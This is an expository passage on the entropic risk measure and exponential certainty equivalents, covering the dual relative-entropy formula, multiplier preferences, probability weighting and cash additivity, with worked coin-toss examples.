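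The exponential certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure only if the weighting function is w(p) = p. With w(p) = p², the toss is worth 17.2. Changing γ cannot reproduce the effect of the weighting, because under the entropic formula a ticket for a very small prize is worth about the probability of winning times the prize for every γ.

The sign convention is a common source of mistakes. Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, count losses as positive, so their exponent is positive too. Putting the payoffs of the toss into their formula gives 62.0, the certainty equivalent of a risk seeker with γ = −0.01, instead of the correct capital requirement, −38.0. Bäuerle and Rieder call the certainty equivalent itself, without the minus sign, the "entropic risk measure", and their γ is negative. Barrieu and El Karoui use γ for the risk tolerance,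 which is 1/γ in the notation here.

Finally, E[exp(−γX)] must be finite. It always is for a bounded payoff. For an unbounded payoff, only large losses can make it infinite, because exp(−γX) is small when X is large and positive. Suppose the loss has an exponential distribution with mean 50. Then E[exp(−γX)] = 1/(1 − 50γ) for γ below 0.02. The capital requirement is 100 log 2 = 69.3 at γ = 0.01 and infinite at γ = 0.02. If the loss is lognormal, the requirement is infinite for every positive γ, even though all moments of the loss are finite. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) note in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that for every nonzero γ, the expectation is infinite for some thick-tailed variables whose moments are all finite.

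### From the best outcome to the worst

Mu and colleagues treat the certainty equivalents for all values of γ as one continuous family, with the mean in the middle and the best and worst outcomes at the ends. The values for the toss are as follows.

| γ | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 93.1 |
| −0.01 | 62.0 |
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 48.8 |
| 0.01 | 38.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 |

To see why C(X) tends to the worst outcome as γ grows, suppose that the worst outcome m has probability p. Then E[exp(−γX)] is at least p exp(−γm) and at most exp(−γm). Taking logarithms and dividing by −γ gives

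m ≤ C(X) ≤ m + (1/γ) log(1/p),

and the last term vanishes as γ grows. If X has no worst outcome with positive probability, the same argument works with an amount slightly above the lower limit of X and the probability of falling below that amount. The other end of the family follows by symmetry. Changing the sign of γ gives the same result as valuing −X with the original γ and then changing the sign of the answer, and the worst outcome of −X is the negative of the best outcome of X.

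The upper bound also implies that, at γ = 0.01, a fair coin toss that pays nothing on tails is worth at most 69.3, even if it pays a billion on heads.

### Mean, variance and the rest of the distribution

Mu and colleagues point out that statisticians know this certainty equivalent as the normalised cumulant generating function. The cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … of X are the numbers in the power series

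log E[exp(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + …

Putting t = −γ and dividing by −γ gives, for small γ,

C(X) = κ₁ − (γ/2)κ₂ + (γ²/6)κ₃ − (γ³/24)κ₄ + …

The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high outcomes. The fourth is the average fourth power of the deviation, minus three times the squared variance. As γ tends to 0, only the mean remains.

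For the toss, the mean is 50, the variance is 2,500, the third cumulant is 0 and the fourth is −12.5 million. With γ = 0.01, the first four terms are 50 − 12.5 + 0 + 0.5, which already add up to 38.0.

Because of the third term, two payoffs with the same mean and variance can have different certainty equivalents. One payoff gives 150 with probability 0.2 and 25 otherwise. The other gives 75 with probability 0.8 and loses 50 otherwise. Both have mean 50 and variance 2,500, but the first has a certainty equivalent of 40.4 and the second 34.6. Under exponential utility, a payoff with a small chance of a large gain is therefore worth more than one with the same mean and variance but a small chance of a large loss.

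Stopping after the variance term can be very inaccurate when γ is large relative to the stakes. At γ = 0.1, the first two terms for the toss give 50 − 125 = −75, which is below the toss's lowest payoff. The true value is 6.9. Adding later terms doesn't fix the error, because the series for this toss converges only when γ is below about 0.031.

For a normally distributed payoff, the first two terms are exact. If X has mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−γX)] = exp(−γμ + γ²σ²/2), so

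C(X) = μ − γσ²/2.

With mean 50, variance 2,500 and γ = 0.01, this is 37.5. Scoring payoffs by their mean minus a multiple of the variance can violate monotonicity, as the toss showed, but not when all the payoffs are normal. For one normal payoff to be at least as likely as another to exceed an amount, whatever the amount, the two must have the same variance, and the score then ranks them by their means.

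### Changing the currency or the stakes

γ has to change with the currency because every term in the series is an amount of money. The variance is in units of money squared, so γ is in units of one over money. If γ is 0.01 per euro, someone who valued the toss in cents without converting γ would get 69 cents instead of 38 euros. The risk tolerance 1/γ is easier to interpret because it is an amount of money, here 100 euros.

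The formula for C also shows how the value depends on the stakes. If C with a subscript denotes the certainty equivalent for that risk aversion, then

C_γ(kX) = k × C_kγ(X) for every k > 0.

Multiplying the stakes by k therefore changes the value per unit of stake by the same amount as multiplying the risk aversion by k. A toss for 1,000 is worth 69.3, far less than ten times the 38.0 that a toss for 100 is worth. The entropic risk measure is thus not scale invariant, a property known in risk theory as positive homogeneity.

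A coherent risk measure is a convex risk measure that is also positively homogeneous. The entropic risk measure is convex but not positively homogeneous, so it is not coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, regard positive homogeneity as questionable because it makes every multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large. For example, suppose a position gains 60 or loses 30 with equal chances. At γ = 0.01 its entropic measure is −5.2, so it needs no capital. Ten times the position could lose 300, and its entropic measure is 230.7. A coherent measure that gave −5.2 for the original position would give −52 for the larger one.

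As the stakes shrink, the value per unit tends to the mean. Liebrich and Wang use this to infer the probabilities behind an observed risk measure, because a ticket that pays a tiny amount if an event happens has a value per unit close to the event's probability, whatever γ is. They also consider fixed losses on events of small probability. In the notation used here, a loss of l with very small probability p requires capital of about p(exp(γl) − 1)/γ. At γ = 0.01, this is 1.7 times the expected loss when l is 100 and 29 times when l is 500. A person with this utility would therefore pay a large mark-up to insure against a rare, large loss but almost none for a small one.

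### Why diversification never raises the risk

A risk measure is convex if

ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y)

for every λ between 0 and 1. To prove this for the entropic measure, let A = exp(−γX)/E[exp(−γX)] and B = exp(−γY)/E[exp(−γY)]. Both are positive and have mean 1. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so A^λ B^(1−λ) ≤ λA + (1 − λ)B in every state, and the right-hand side has mean 1. Therefore

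E[exp(−γ(λX + (1 − λ)Y))] ≤ E[exp(−γX)]^λ × E[exp(−γY)]^(1−λ).

Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives the result. If γ is negative, the division reverses the inequality, so the first condition requires a positive γ.

For example, half of each of two independent coin tosses for 100 is worth 43.8 in total at γ = 0.01, while a single toss is worth 38.0. At γ = −0.01 the two halves are worth 56.2 and a single toss is worth 62.0, so the risk seeker prefers the single toss.

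### The dual formula

The word "entropic" comes from a second formula for the same number. Let P be the reference distribution, the one used to compute the expectations so far, and let Q be another distribution over the same outcomes. The relative entropy of Q with respect to P measures how far Q departs from P. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ under P and qᵢ under Q, it is

H(Q|P) = the sum over i of qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

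The relative entropy H(Q|P) is infinite if Q assigns positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = P. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is strict unless t = 1. Applying it to t = pᵢ/qᵢ and averaging over Q gives −H(Q|P) ≤ 0.

For a bounded payoff and γ > 0, the dual formula is

C(X) = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[X] + H(Q|P)/γ },

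where E_Q is the expectation under Q. Laeven and Stadje credit the result to the mathematician Imre Csiszár.

The proof starts from the distribution that will turn out to be the minimiser. Multiply each reference probability by exp(−γxᵢ) and rescale so that the total is 1:

qᵢ* = pᵢ exp(−γxᵢ)/E[exp(−γX)].

This is the exponentially tilted distribution, which actuaries call the Esscher distribution after Fredrik Esscher. It moves probability from high outcomes to low ones. Since E[exp(−γX)] = exp(−γC(X)), taking logarithms gives

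xᵢ = C(X) − (1/γ) log(qᵢ*/pᵢ).

Now average both sides under any distribution Q and add H(Q|P)/γ. The terms in pᵢ cancel, leaving

E_Q[X] + H(Q|P)/γ = C(X) + H(Q|Q*)/γ.

The last term is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when Q = Q*. So the minimum is C(X), and only the tilted distribution Q* attains it. For continuous distributions, the same proof works with densities in place of probability ratios.

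In the toss, the reference distribution gives each outcome probability 1/2. Tilting multiplies the weight on 100 by exp(−1) = 0.368 and leaves the weight on 0 unchanged, so the probability of 0 rises to 1/1.368 = 0.731. The table compares this distribution with others.

| Probability of receiving 0 | Mean under Q | Entropy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 2.0 | 42.0 |
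| 0.731 | 26.9 | 11.1 | 38.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 36.8 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

For a normal payoff, tilting lowers the mean by γσ² and leaves the variance unchanged. The entropy term adds back half of that reduction, γσ²/2. With mean 50, variance 2,500 and γ = 0.01, the tilted mean is 25 and the entropy term is 12.5, so their sum is again 37.5.

The dual formula also shows that C(X) falls or stays the same as γ rises, because a higher γ makes the entropy term smaller for every Q other than P. If γ is negative, the identity in the proof still holds, but its last term is now at most 0, so the minimum becomes a maximum. The risk seeker's certainty equivalent is then the largest value, over all distributions Q, of the mean of X under Q minus a deduction for relative entropy.

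### Tilted probabilities as prices

The tilted probabilities also give the prices at which someone who holds X would trade very small amounts of other payoffs. Adding a small multiple ε of a payoff Y changes the certainty equivalent by about εE_Q*[Y], because the derivative of C(X + εY) at ε = 0 is E[Y exp(−γX)]/E[exp(−γX)]. *Looking for appropriate qualification conditions for subdifferential formulae and dual representations* (2010) gives the corresponding gradient of the risk measure for γ = 1.

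Suppose someone holds the ticket that pays 100 on heads. They would pay about 0.73 per unit for a small additional ticket on tails, but only 0.27 per unit for one on heads, though heads and tails are equally likely. The ticket on tails is worth more to them because it pays when the first ticket pays nothing. The two prices add up to 1, as cash additivity requires, because a unit on heads and a unit on tails together pay one unit for certain.

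### Other penalties

Changing the sign of the dual formula gives ρ(X) as the maximum over Q of E_Q[−X] − H(Q|P)/γ, the form in *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018). Under mild continuity conditions, every convex risk measure has such a formula, with some penalty α(Q) in place of H(Q|P)/γ. In *Convex Risk Measures*, Föllmer and Knispel interpret each distribution Q as a plausible model and its penalty as a sign of how seriously to take it. The capital requirement is then the largest value of expected loss minus penalty across the models.

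For a coherent risk measure, the penalty is always either zero or infinite, so each model is either included without penalty or excluded. Expected Shortfall and the Entropic Value-at-Risk are both coherent. The Entropic Value-at-Risk sets a fixed limit on relative entropy instead of applying a penalty that increases with it.

The entropic risk measure is not positively homogeneous because its penalty is gradual. Raising the stakes widens the gap in expected payoff between a good and a bad model, but the penalty for moving from one to the other stays the same. The minimising distribution therefore moves further from the reference distribution. In a coin toss for 1,000, it gives the zero outcome a probability of 0.99995.

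### Risk aversion or distrust of the model

There are two ways to explain why someone values the toss at 38.0. In the original formula, the person is sure the coin is fair and has a concave utility for money. In the dual formula, they value money linearly but aren't sure the coin is fair, so they consider less favourable probabilities and take them less seriously the further they are from one half. Bäuerle and Rieder describe the second explanation as a game against nature, in which an opponent chooses the distribution.

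The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the second reading into economics in 2001 under the name of multiplier preferences. As Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, presents it, the decision maker has a best guess P about the probabilities and values a payoff by

the minimum over Q of { E_Q[u(X)] + θH(Q|P) }.

The parameter θ measures trust in P. When u is linear and θ = 1/γ, the valuation is the exponential certainty equivalent, so a high γ means little trust. Laeven and Stadje also interpret the limits in terms of trust. Someone who trusts P completely values the payoff at its mean under P, while someone who doesn't trust it at all uses P only to determine which outcomes are possible and values the payoff at the worst of them.

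Strzalecki's axioms distinguish relative entropy from other penalties. States of the world have unknown probabilities, and in each state the person receives a lottery with known probabilities. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini had already found axioms for preferences with a general penalty. Under one of these axioms, if two options are mixed with the same lottery in the same proportions, replacing that lottery with another does not reverse the preference between the mixtures. Under another, a person who is indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Strzalecki adds Savage's sure-thing principle, under which states where two options give the same result do not affect the choice between them. If at least three separate events matter to the person, the full set of axioms holds exactly when the penalty is θ times relative entropy (or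 when the person fully trusts P).

The sure-thing principle leads to an ordinary average of φ(u(X)) for some increasing function φ. The axiom about mixing implies that adding the same amount of utility in every state does not change the ranking, so φ(x + k) = a(k) + b(k)φ(x). This is the equation from the cash-additivity proof, with utility in place of money. Its increasing solutions are linear or exponential, and the second axiom excludes the risk-seeking ones. The dual formula then turns the exponential into relative entropy, which none of the axioms assumes.

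Choices that all depend on the same unknown probabilities cannot separate distrust from risk aversion, because the two formulas always give the same ranking. Separating them requires a second source of uncertainty, as in Daniel Ellsberg's example with two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. A person with exponential utility who gives red a probability of one half in both urns values a bet that pays 100 on red at 38.0 for either urn. A person with linear utility and θ = 100 values it at 50 for the known urn and 38.0 for the unknown one. Strzalecki proposes measuring both parameters this way, first inferring the curvature of u from the value of the bet on the known urn, then inferring θ from the value of the bet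 on the unknown urn.

Multiplier preferences with finite θ are cash additive for both urns only if the utility u is linear. By the theorem for expected utility, cash additivity for the urn with known odds requires u to be linear or exponential. For the urn with unknown odds, −exp(−u(x)/θ) must also be linear or exponential, and it is neither when u is exponential. A person whose multiplier preferences are cash additive for both urns is therefore neutral towards known risks, and all their caution comes from distrust of the model.

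Laeven and Stadje also consider a person who has several reference distributions and takes the lowest certainty equivalent. If the probability of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the toss is worth 29.1 at γ = 0.01, which is its value when the probability is 0.4. They prove that, under technical conditions, cash additivity still forces utility to be linear or exponential in this model.

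## What changes when exponential utility is combined with probability weighting?

Exponential utility satisfies exp(−γx) = 1 − γu(x), and rank-dependent utility is an average of utilities whose weights add up to 1. Setting u(c) = V(X) therefore gives

C(X) = −(1/γ) log(the sum over i of πᵢ exp(−γxᵢ)),

where πᵢ is the decision weight of the i-th best outcome. This is the exponential certainty equivalent with decision weights in place of probabilities. With w(p) = p² and γ = 0.01, the payoff of 90, 60 or 0 with equal chances is worth 24.4, compared with 42.8 without weighting and 30 with weighting and linear utility.

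For a general distribution, let g(s) = 1 − w(1 − s) be the conjugate of w. Then

C(X) = −(1/γ) log ∫₀^∞ g(P(exp(−γX) > t)) dt.

The negative of C is the distortion-exponential risk measure. Tsanakas and Desli derived it as the premium that leaves an insurer indifferent between taking on a claim and doing nothing. They wanted a compromise between two older premiums. The premium based on linear utility and a weighting function is proportional to the size of the risk, while the premium based on exponential utility alone barely exceeds the expected loss when the risk is small.

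Cash additivity holds for every weighting function w, because adding a sure amount does not change the decision weights. But the measure is entropic only if w(p) = p. Changing γ or the reference distribution cannot reproduce the effect of weighting on tickets with small prizes. For example, if w(p) = p² and the coin is fair, a small ticket that pays on heads is worth a quarter of its prize, and so is one that pays on tails. No reference distribution can match both values, because the probabilities of heads and tails must sum to 1.

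### Small stakes and large stakes

The table shows the certainty equivalent of the coin toss per unit of stake, with γ = 0.01 and w(p) = p².

| Stake | Weighting only | Exponential utility only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.499 | 0.249 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.380 | 0.172 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.029 |

The expected value is 0.5 in every row. At a stake of 1, weighting accounts for nearly all of the deduction. At a stake of 1,000, the curvature of the utility function alone deducts 0.431, and weighting deducts only another 0.04.

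Weighting lowers the exponential certainty equivalent by 0.25 at a stake of 1, by 20.8 at 100 and by 40.5 at 1,000. The reduction hardly grows at larger stakes, because its limit is 100 log 1.5, or about 40.5. When the stakes are large, the worst outcome dominates the sum inside the logarithm. Weighting multiplies that term by the ratio of its decision weight to its probability, here 0.75/0.5, and the logarithm turns the ratio into a fixed amount of money. The deduction for curvature has no such limit. At a stake of 1,000, weighting still reduces the value of the toss by more than half, from 69.3 to 28.8.

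Economists call risk aversion first-order if the deduction from the expected value shrinks in proportion to the stake, and second-order if it shrinks in proportion to the square of the stake. Both kinds appear in a single formula when the payoff is normal and w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a), where Φ is the normal distribution function and a is positive. Laeven and Stadje use this function, which the actuary Shaun Wang proposed, as an example. It lowers the mean of a normal payoff by a standard deviations and leaves the variance unchanged, so

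C(X) = μ − aσ − γσ²/2.

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, the two deductions are 0.5 and 0.005 at a standard deviation of 1, both 50 at a standard deviation of 100, and 500 and 5,000 at a standard deviation of 1,000.

First-order risk aversion can keep people out of a market altogether. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, consider an investor choosing whether to buy an asset that, per unit invested, gains R₁ with probability q and otherwise loses R₀. Investing a first small amount is worthwhile only if w(q)R₁ exceeds (1 − w(q))R₀. This condition does not depend on the utility function, because marginal utility at the starting wealth multiplies both sides and cancels. If gain and loss are equally likely and w(p) = p², the gain must be more than three times the loss. Without weighting, the investor would put some money into any asset with a positive expected return.

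The same person would pay at most about 0.25 for a small ticket that pays 1 on heads, but would want at least 0.75 to issue one. At prices in between, they do not trade. Tsanakas and Christofides (2006), in *Risk Exchange with Distorted Probabilities*, mention a similar 1992 result by Dow and Werlang for investors who are unsure of the probabilities.

Eeckhoudt and Laeven also approximate the price of a small risk. Suppose a person gains 10 or loses 10 with equal chances. Someone offers to take a probability of 0.1 away from each outcome and put the combined 0.2 on a middle outcome of −λ. The risk premium is the λ at which the person is indifferent to the offer. If s is the total probability moved and q is the original probability of the gain, then

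λ ≈ (γ/2) × variance + (s/2) × maxiance × w″(q)/w′(q).

The variance and maxiance here are those of a fair bet on plus or minus 10. Maxiance, a term they coined, is the expected value of the better of two independent draws, minus the mean. For this bet it is 5, because the better of two draws is 10 three times out of four. With w(p) = p², the ratio w″/w′ at 1/2 is 2, so the approximation gives λ = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, compared with an exact value of 1.49. If the bet is on plus or minus 1, the first term falls to 0.005 but the second only to 0.1, because the variance shrinks with the square of the stake and the maxiance in proportion to it.

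Tsanakas and Desli illustrate the effect of portfolio size with an insurer whose risk tolerance 1/γ is 2 million. Each unit of business brings a gamma-distributed claim with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.2, and all units move together. The exponential premium is 0.5 per cent above the expected loss for 100,000 units and 39 per cent above it for 5 million. Tsanakas and Desli argue that an insurer needs a margin on small portfolios too, so they add the weighting function w(p) = (exp(4p) − 1)/(exp(4) − 1), which on its own adds roughly 45 per cent to the expected loss at every size. The combined premium stays close to the premium from weighting alone for small portfolios and rises above it for large ones.

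Tsanakas and Desli also compared the premium for two positively correlated claims with the sum of their separate premiums. With weighting alone, pooling the claims always lowered the total premium. With exponential utility alone, pooling always raised it, which would encourage an insurer to split even a tiny portfolio. With both, pooling lowered the total for small portfolios and raised it for large ones. They consider this the right pattern, although the portfolio size at which the effect reverses depends entirely on the chosen γ and w.

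### When does a person dislike every spread?

A mean-preserving spread makes a payoff riskier without changing its expected value. The basic step moves a small amount from one outcome to a better one with the same probability. Tsanakas and Christofides cite a 1987 theorem by Chew, Karni and Safra that a person with rank-dependent utility dislikes every mean-preserving spread if and only if u is concave and w is convex.

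If u is concave, the basic step lowers the utility of the worse outcome at least as much as it raises the utility of the better one. If w is also convex, the worse outcome has at least as large a decision weight, because w rises at least as much over a later interval of the same length. The step therefore cannot raise V. Repeating it produces every mean-preserving spread, in the limit if necessary, so no such spread can raise V.

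Conversely, if w is not convex, some outcome has a larger decision weight than a worse outcome of the same probability. If the two amounts are so close that their marginal utilities are nearly equal, spreading them apart raises V. If w is convex but u is not concave, one can choose two outcomes that are adjacent in rank and have such small probabilities that their decision weights are nearly equal. Spreading them apart then raises V if they lie where marginal utility is increasing. Exponential utility with γ > 0 is always concave, so the condition reduces to w being convex.

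Always preferring the expected value for certain is a weaker requirement than disliking every mean-preserving spread. Under exponential utility, it holds exactly when w(p) ≤ p for every p. This condition is sufficient because it keeps V at or below the expected utility, which is already no higher than the utility of the mean. It is necessary because a ticket paying a small prize with probability p is worth about w(p) times the prize, which is more than its expected value if w(p) > p. But a function can lie below the diagonal without being convex. For example, w could run in straight lines from 0 at p = 0 to 0.1 at 0.4, 0.5 at 0.6 and 1 at 1. If an outcome that occupies the ranks from 0.4 to 0.8 is split into two halves, one better and one worse by the same small amount, the better half has a weight of 0.4 and the worse half 0.25, so the person welcomes the split.

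In the theorem's comparative version, one person is more averse to spreads than another exactly when their utility function is a concave transformation of the other's and their weighting function is a convex transformation of the other's. For smooth functions, this means that both −u″/u′ and w″/w′ are at least as high everywhere for the more averse person. Wakker and Yang (2021), in *Concave/convex weighting and utility functions for risk*, characterise concave and convex utility and weighting functions without even assuming continuity. They also found that in Yaari's dual theory, where utility is linear, the convexity conditions for mixing probabilities and for mixing payments are logically equivalent. For instance, under w(p) = p², mixing the payments of a sure 100 and a sure 0 equally gives a sure 50, while an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth only 25. The convexity of w explains both the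 liking for mixing payments and the dislike of mixing probabilities.

### Inverse-S-shaped weighting

Many studies of choice use a weighting function that is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. A common example is Drazen Prelec's w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^α) with α between 0 and 1, which changes from concave to convex at p = 1/e (about 0.37). The second term in Eeckhoudt and Laeven's approximation changes sign at the same point, so weighting makes a person averse to some small spreads and fond of others.

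With α = 0.65, a 5 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.130, and a 5 per cent chance of a loss has a weight of 0.135. At γ = 0.01, the person would pay 8.6 for a 5 per cent chance of winning 100 and 20.9 to insure against a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, although the expected gain and the expected loss are both 5. Tsanakas and Desli mention this combination of gambling and insuring as a common violation of expected utility. The combination depends on the stake, since a 5 per cent chance of winning 1,000 is worth only 13.9 to this person, far below its expected value of 50. At that stake, the curvature of the utility function has a larger effect than the extra weight on the prize.

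The certainty equivalent remains monotone and cash additive, but its negative is no longer a convex risk measure. For example, if two tickets each pay 100 with probability 0.05, on events that cannot both happen, then holding half of each pays 50 with probability 0.1. The two halves are worth 7.3 together, less than the 8.6 that either whole ticket is worth, so diversification makes the person worse off. Without weighting, the two halves would be worth 4.0, more than the 3.2 for a whole ticket.

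### Convex weighting as a worst case

When w is convex, the decision weights are the probabilities of a pessimistic model. Let M be the set of distributions Q that give every event A a probability of at least w(P(A)). For the fair coin and w(p) = p², this means every coin whose chance of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4. Then

C(X) = the minimum over Q in M of C_Q(X),

where C_Q is the exponential certainty equivalent computed with the probabilities of Q.

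The proof splits the utility of the payoff into layers. Any Q in M gives the i best outcomes a total probability of at least w(p₁ + … + pᵢ), so each layer counts at least as much under Q as it does in V(X), and E_Q[u(X)] ≥ V(X). Equality holds for the distribution that uses the decision weights πᵢ as probabilities. This distribution belongs to M if it gives every event A a probability of at least w(P(A)). The probability it gives A is the sum of the increases in w over the ranks that A occupies. Because w is convex, moving those ranks to the top of the order would make no increase larger, and the increases would then add up to w(P(A)), so the original sum is at least w(P(A)).

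Changing the sign gives Tsanakas and Desli's form of the measure:

ρ(X) = the maximum over Q in M of ρ_Q(X),

where ρ_Q is the entropic risk measure under Q. Each ρ_Q is convex, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so ρ is a convex risk measure whenever w is convex.

The worst model depends on the payoff. For a ticket on heads, it is the coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, and for a ticket on tails, it is the coin that lands tails a quarter of the time. Both tickets can therefore be worth 17.2, and two small tickets that together pay a sure 1 are worth only about 0.25 each when valued separately.

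Applying the dual formula for the entropic measure to every Q in M gives

C(X) = the minimum over R of { E_R[X] + (1/γ) × the smallest H(R|Q) over Q in M }.

A model is penalized for its relative entropy with respect to the nearest member of M, so models in M carry no penalty. In the toss, the chance of receiving nothing can rise from 0.5 to 0.75 without penalty. Exponential utility then raises it to 0.891, where the mean is 10.9 and the penalty 6.3, for a total of 17.2. At small stakes this second increase almost disappears, but the increase to 0.75 remains. A more convex w makes M larger. Tsanakas and Christofides prove that if w″/w′ is at least as high everywhere for one person as for another, the first person's set contains the second's.

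Tsanakas and Desli connect the worst case with the risk that an insurer goes bankrupt. Suppose each year's claims are independent with the same distribution, and the insurer charges the entropic premium, (1/γ) log E[exp(γ × claims)]. If it starts with a surplus of S, the probability that the surplus ever falls below zero is at most exp(−γS), provided the claims have thin enough tails. With γ = 0.01 and a surplus of 500, the bound is less than 0.7 per cent. If the insurer charges the premium for the worst model in M, the same bound holds whichever model in M is true.

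Weighting also affects how people share risks. Two people with exponential utility who agree on the probabilities do best by dividing their combined risk in proportion to their risk tolerances. Laeven and Stadje show that this division is still optimal for worst-case measures if the same model is worst for both people. In Tsanakas and Christofides's model of an insurance market, firms with different weighting functions also bet against each other, and the bets disappear if all the firms have the same w.

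### Entropy coherent and entropy convex measures

Laeven and Stadje place the worst-case formula in a larger family. They call a risk measure entropy coherent if it is the largest entropic value over some set M of models, all with the same γ. The set does not have to come from a weighting function. They call it entropy convex if each model also has a penalty c(Q), the smallest of which is zero, so that

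ρ(X) = the supremum over Q of { ρ_Q(X) − c(Q) }.

Both families include the limit γ = 0. The distortion-exponential measure is entropy coherent for every convex w. One example combines exponential utility with the weighting function of Conditional Value-at-Risk. It is meant for someone who cares only about bad outcomes and does not fully trust the model even for those. If only one model has zero penalty in the dual formula, an entropy coherent measure must be either the entropic risk measure or the expected loss.

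The main theorem characterizes when the certainty equivalent is cash additive under three theories of choice with uncertain probabilities. The disutility of a payoff is ℓ = −u. Under multiple priors, a person evaluates a payoff using the worst model in a set. Under homothetic preferences, the person discounts less plausible models Q by a factor β(Q) between 0 and 1. Under variational preferences, the person subtracts a penalty α(Q) instead.

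| Preferences | What the person minimises | If cash additive, −C is |
|---|---|---|
| multiple priors | the largest E_Q[ℓ(X)] | entropy coherent |
| homothetic | the largest β(Q)E_Q[ℓ(X)] | entropy convex |
| variational | the largest E_Q[ℓ(X)] − α(Q) | a convex risk measure |

As under multiple priors, utility must be linear or exponential in the other two cases. Adding a sure amount m shifts linear disutility by −m but multiplies exponential disutility by exp(−γm), so the two kinds of utility allow different penalties. Exponential utility allows a multiplicative discount β(Q), which becomes an additive penalty, c(Q) = −(1/γ) log β(Q), after taking logarithms. If a person gives the fair coin a factor of 1 and the coin with a quarter chance of heads a factor of 0.9, the toss is worth 27.7, the smaller of 38.0 and 17.2 + 10.5. Adding 100 to both outcomes raises this value by 100.

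Subtracting a penalty preserves cash additivity under linear utility but generally violates it under exponential utility, because adding m rescales the expected disutility but not the penalty. Suppose that ℓ(x) = exp(−0.01x), that the fair coin has no penalty and that the biased coin has a penalty of 0.1. The toss is then worth 29.8. Adding 100 to both outcomes makes the penalty larger relative to the expected disutility, so the fair coin becomes the worse case and the value rises to 138.0, an increase of 108 rather than 100. Laeven and Stadje prove that variational preferences with exponential utility are cash additive only if every penalty is zero or infinite, in which case the measure is entropy coherent.

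The theorem requires a probability space rich enough to contain a uniformly distributed random variable and a valuation that is continuous along decreasing sequences of payoffs. For each bounded payoff, some model must attain the worst case. For multiple priors and homothetic preferences, disutility must be continuous, grow without limit as losses grow, reach or come arbitrarily close to zero, and have three continuous derivatives where it is positive. For variational preferences, u must be concave with three continuous derivatives everywhere, and disutility must either fall without limit as gains grow or rise faster than linearly as losses grow. The models whose penalty is below any given level must also form a uniformly integrable set, which prevents them from concentrating probability on ever rarer events.

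The first two conditions exclude an exception that arises with finitely many states. In that setting, a person who considers every model possible values each payoff at its worst outcome. This rule is cash additive for any u because u⁻¹ cancels u, as it does for quantiles. On a rich space, the rule fails the second condition because a payoff can come arbitrarily close to its lower limit while having zero probability of reaching it.

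Laeven and Stadje also show that one can replace cash additivity in the theorem with two other requirements: that ρ is convex and that a sure amount is its own certainty equivalent. For any λ between 0 and 1, X + m is a mixture of X/λ and the sure amount m/(1 − λ), so convexity gives

ρ(X + m) ≤ λρ(X/λ) − m.

As λ approaches 1, this becomes ρ(X + m) ≤ ρ(X) − m by continuity. Applying the same inequality to X + m, with −m in place of m, gives the reverse inequality, so ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m.

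The argument works only if payoffs can be of any size and either sign. Logarithmic utility is defined only for positive amounts, and for those amounts it meets both requirements without being cash additive. The first inequality still holds for positive m, so adding m raises the certainty equivalent by at least m, as it did with the toss for 100 or 200.

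## When do the certainty equivalents of independent payoffs add up?

Two independent coin tosses, each paying 100 or 0, together pay 200 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4. Under exponential utility with γ = 0.01, the pair is worth 76.0, exactly twice the 38.0 that one toss is worth. If we add the weighting function w(p) = p², the pair is worth 46.2, but the separate values of the two tosses add up to 34.4. Someone with these preferences would sell either toss for 18 if they considered it in isolation, but would refuse 36 for the pair.

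Independent additivity is the requirement that C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y) whenever X and Y are statistically independent. If C is normalised, this implies cash additivity, because a sure amount m is independent of every payoff:

C(X + m) = C(X) + C(m) = C(X) + m.

Under expected utility, the converse is also true. Cash additivity makes utility linear or exponential. Expected values always add up, and under exponential utility independence gives

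E[exp(−γ(X + Y))] = E[exp(−γX)] × E[exp(−γY)],

which the logarithm turns into a sum. Mu and colleagues prove that under expected utility an apparently weaker condition is enough. If adding an independent risk with mean zero never reverses a choice, an increasing u must already be linear or exponential.

The converse fails under probability weighting, as the pair worth 46.2 shows. It also fails for quantiles. A ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.6 has a median of 100. Two such independent tickets together pay 200 with probability 0.36 and at least 100 with probability 0.84, so the median of their sum is 100 rather than 200.

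### A choice of route that reverses

Cominetti and Torrico give an example of a problem that can arise without independent additivity. A driver scores each route by its mean travel time plus its standard deviation and prefers lower scores. Two routes with normally distributed travel times lead to a junction. The steady route has mean 11 and variance 1, so it scores 12. The fast route has mean 10 and variance 5, so it scores 12.24, and the driver takes the steady route.

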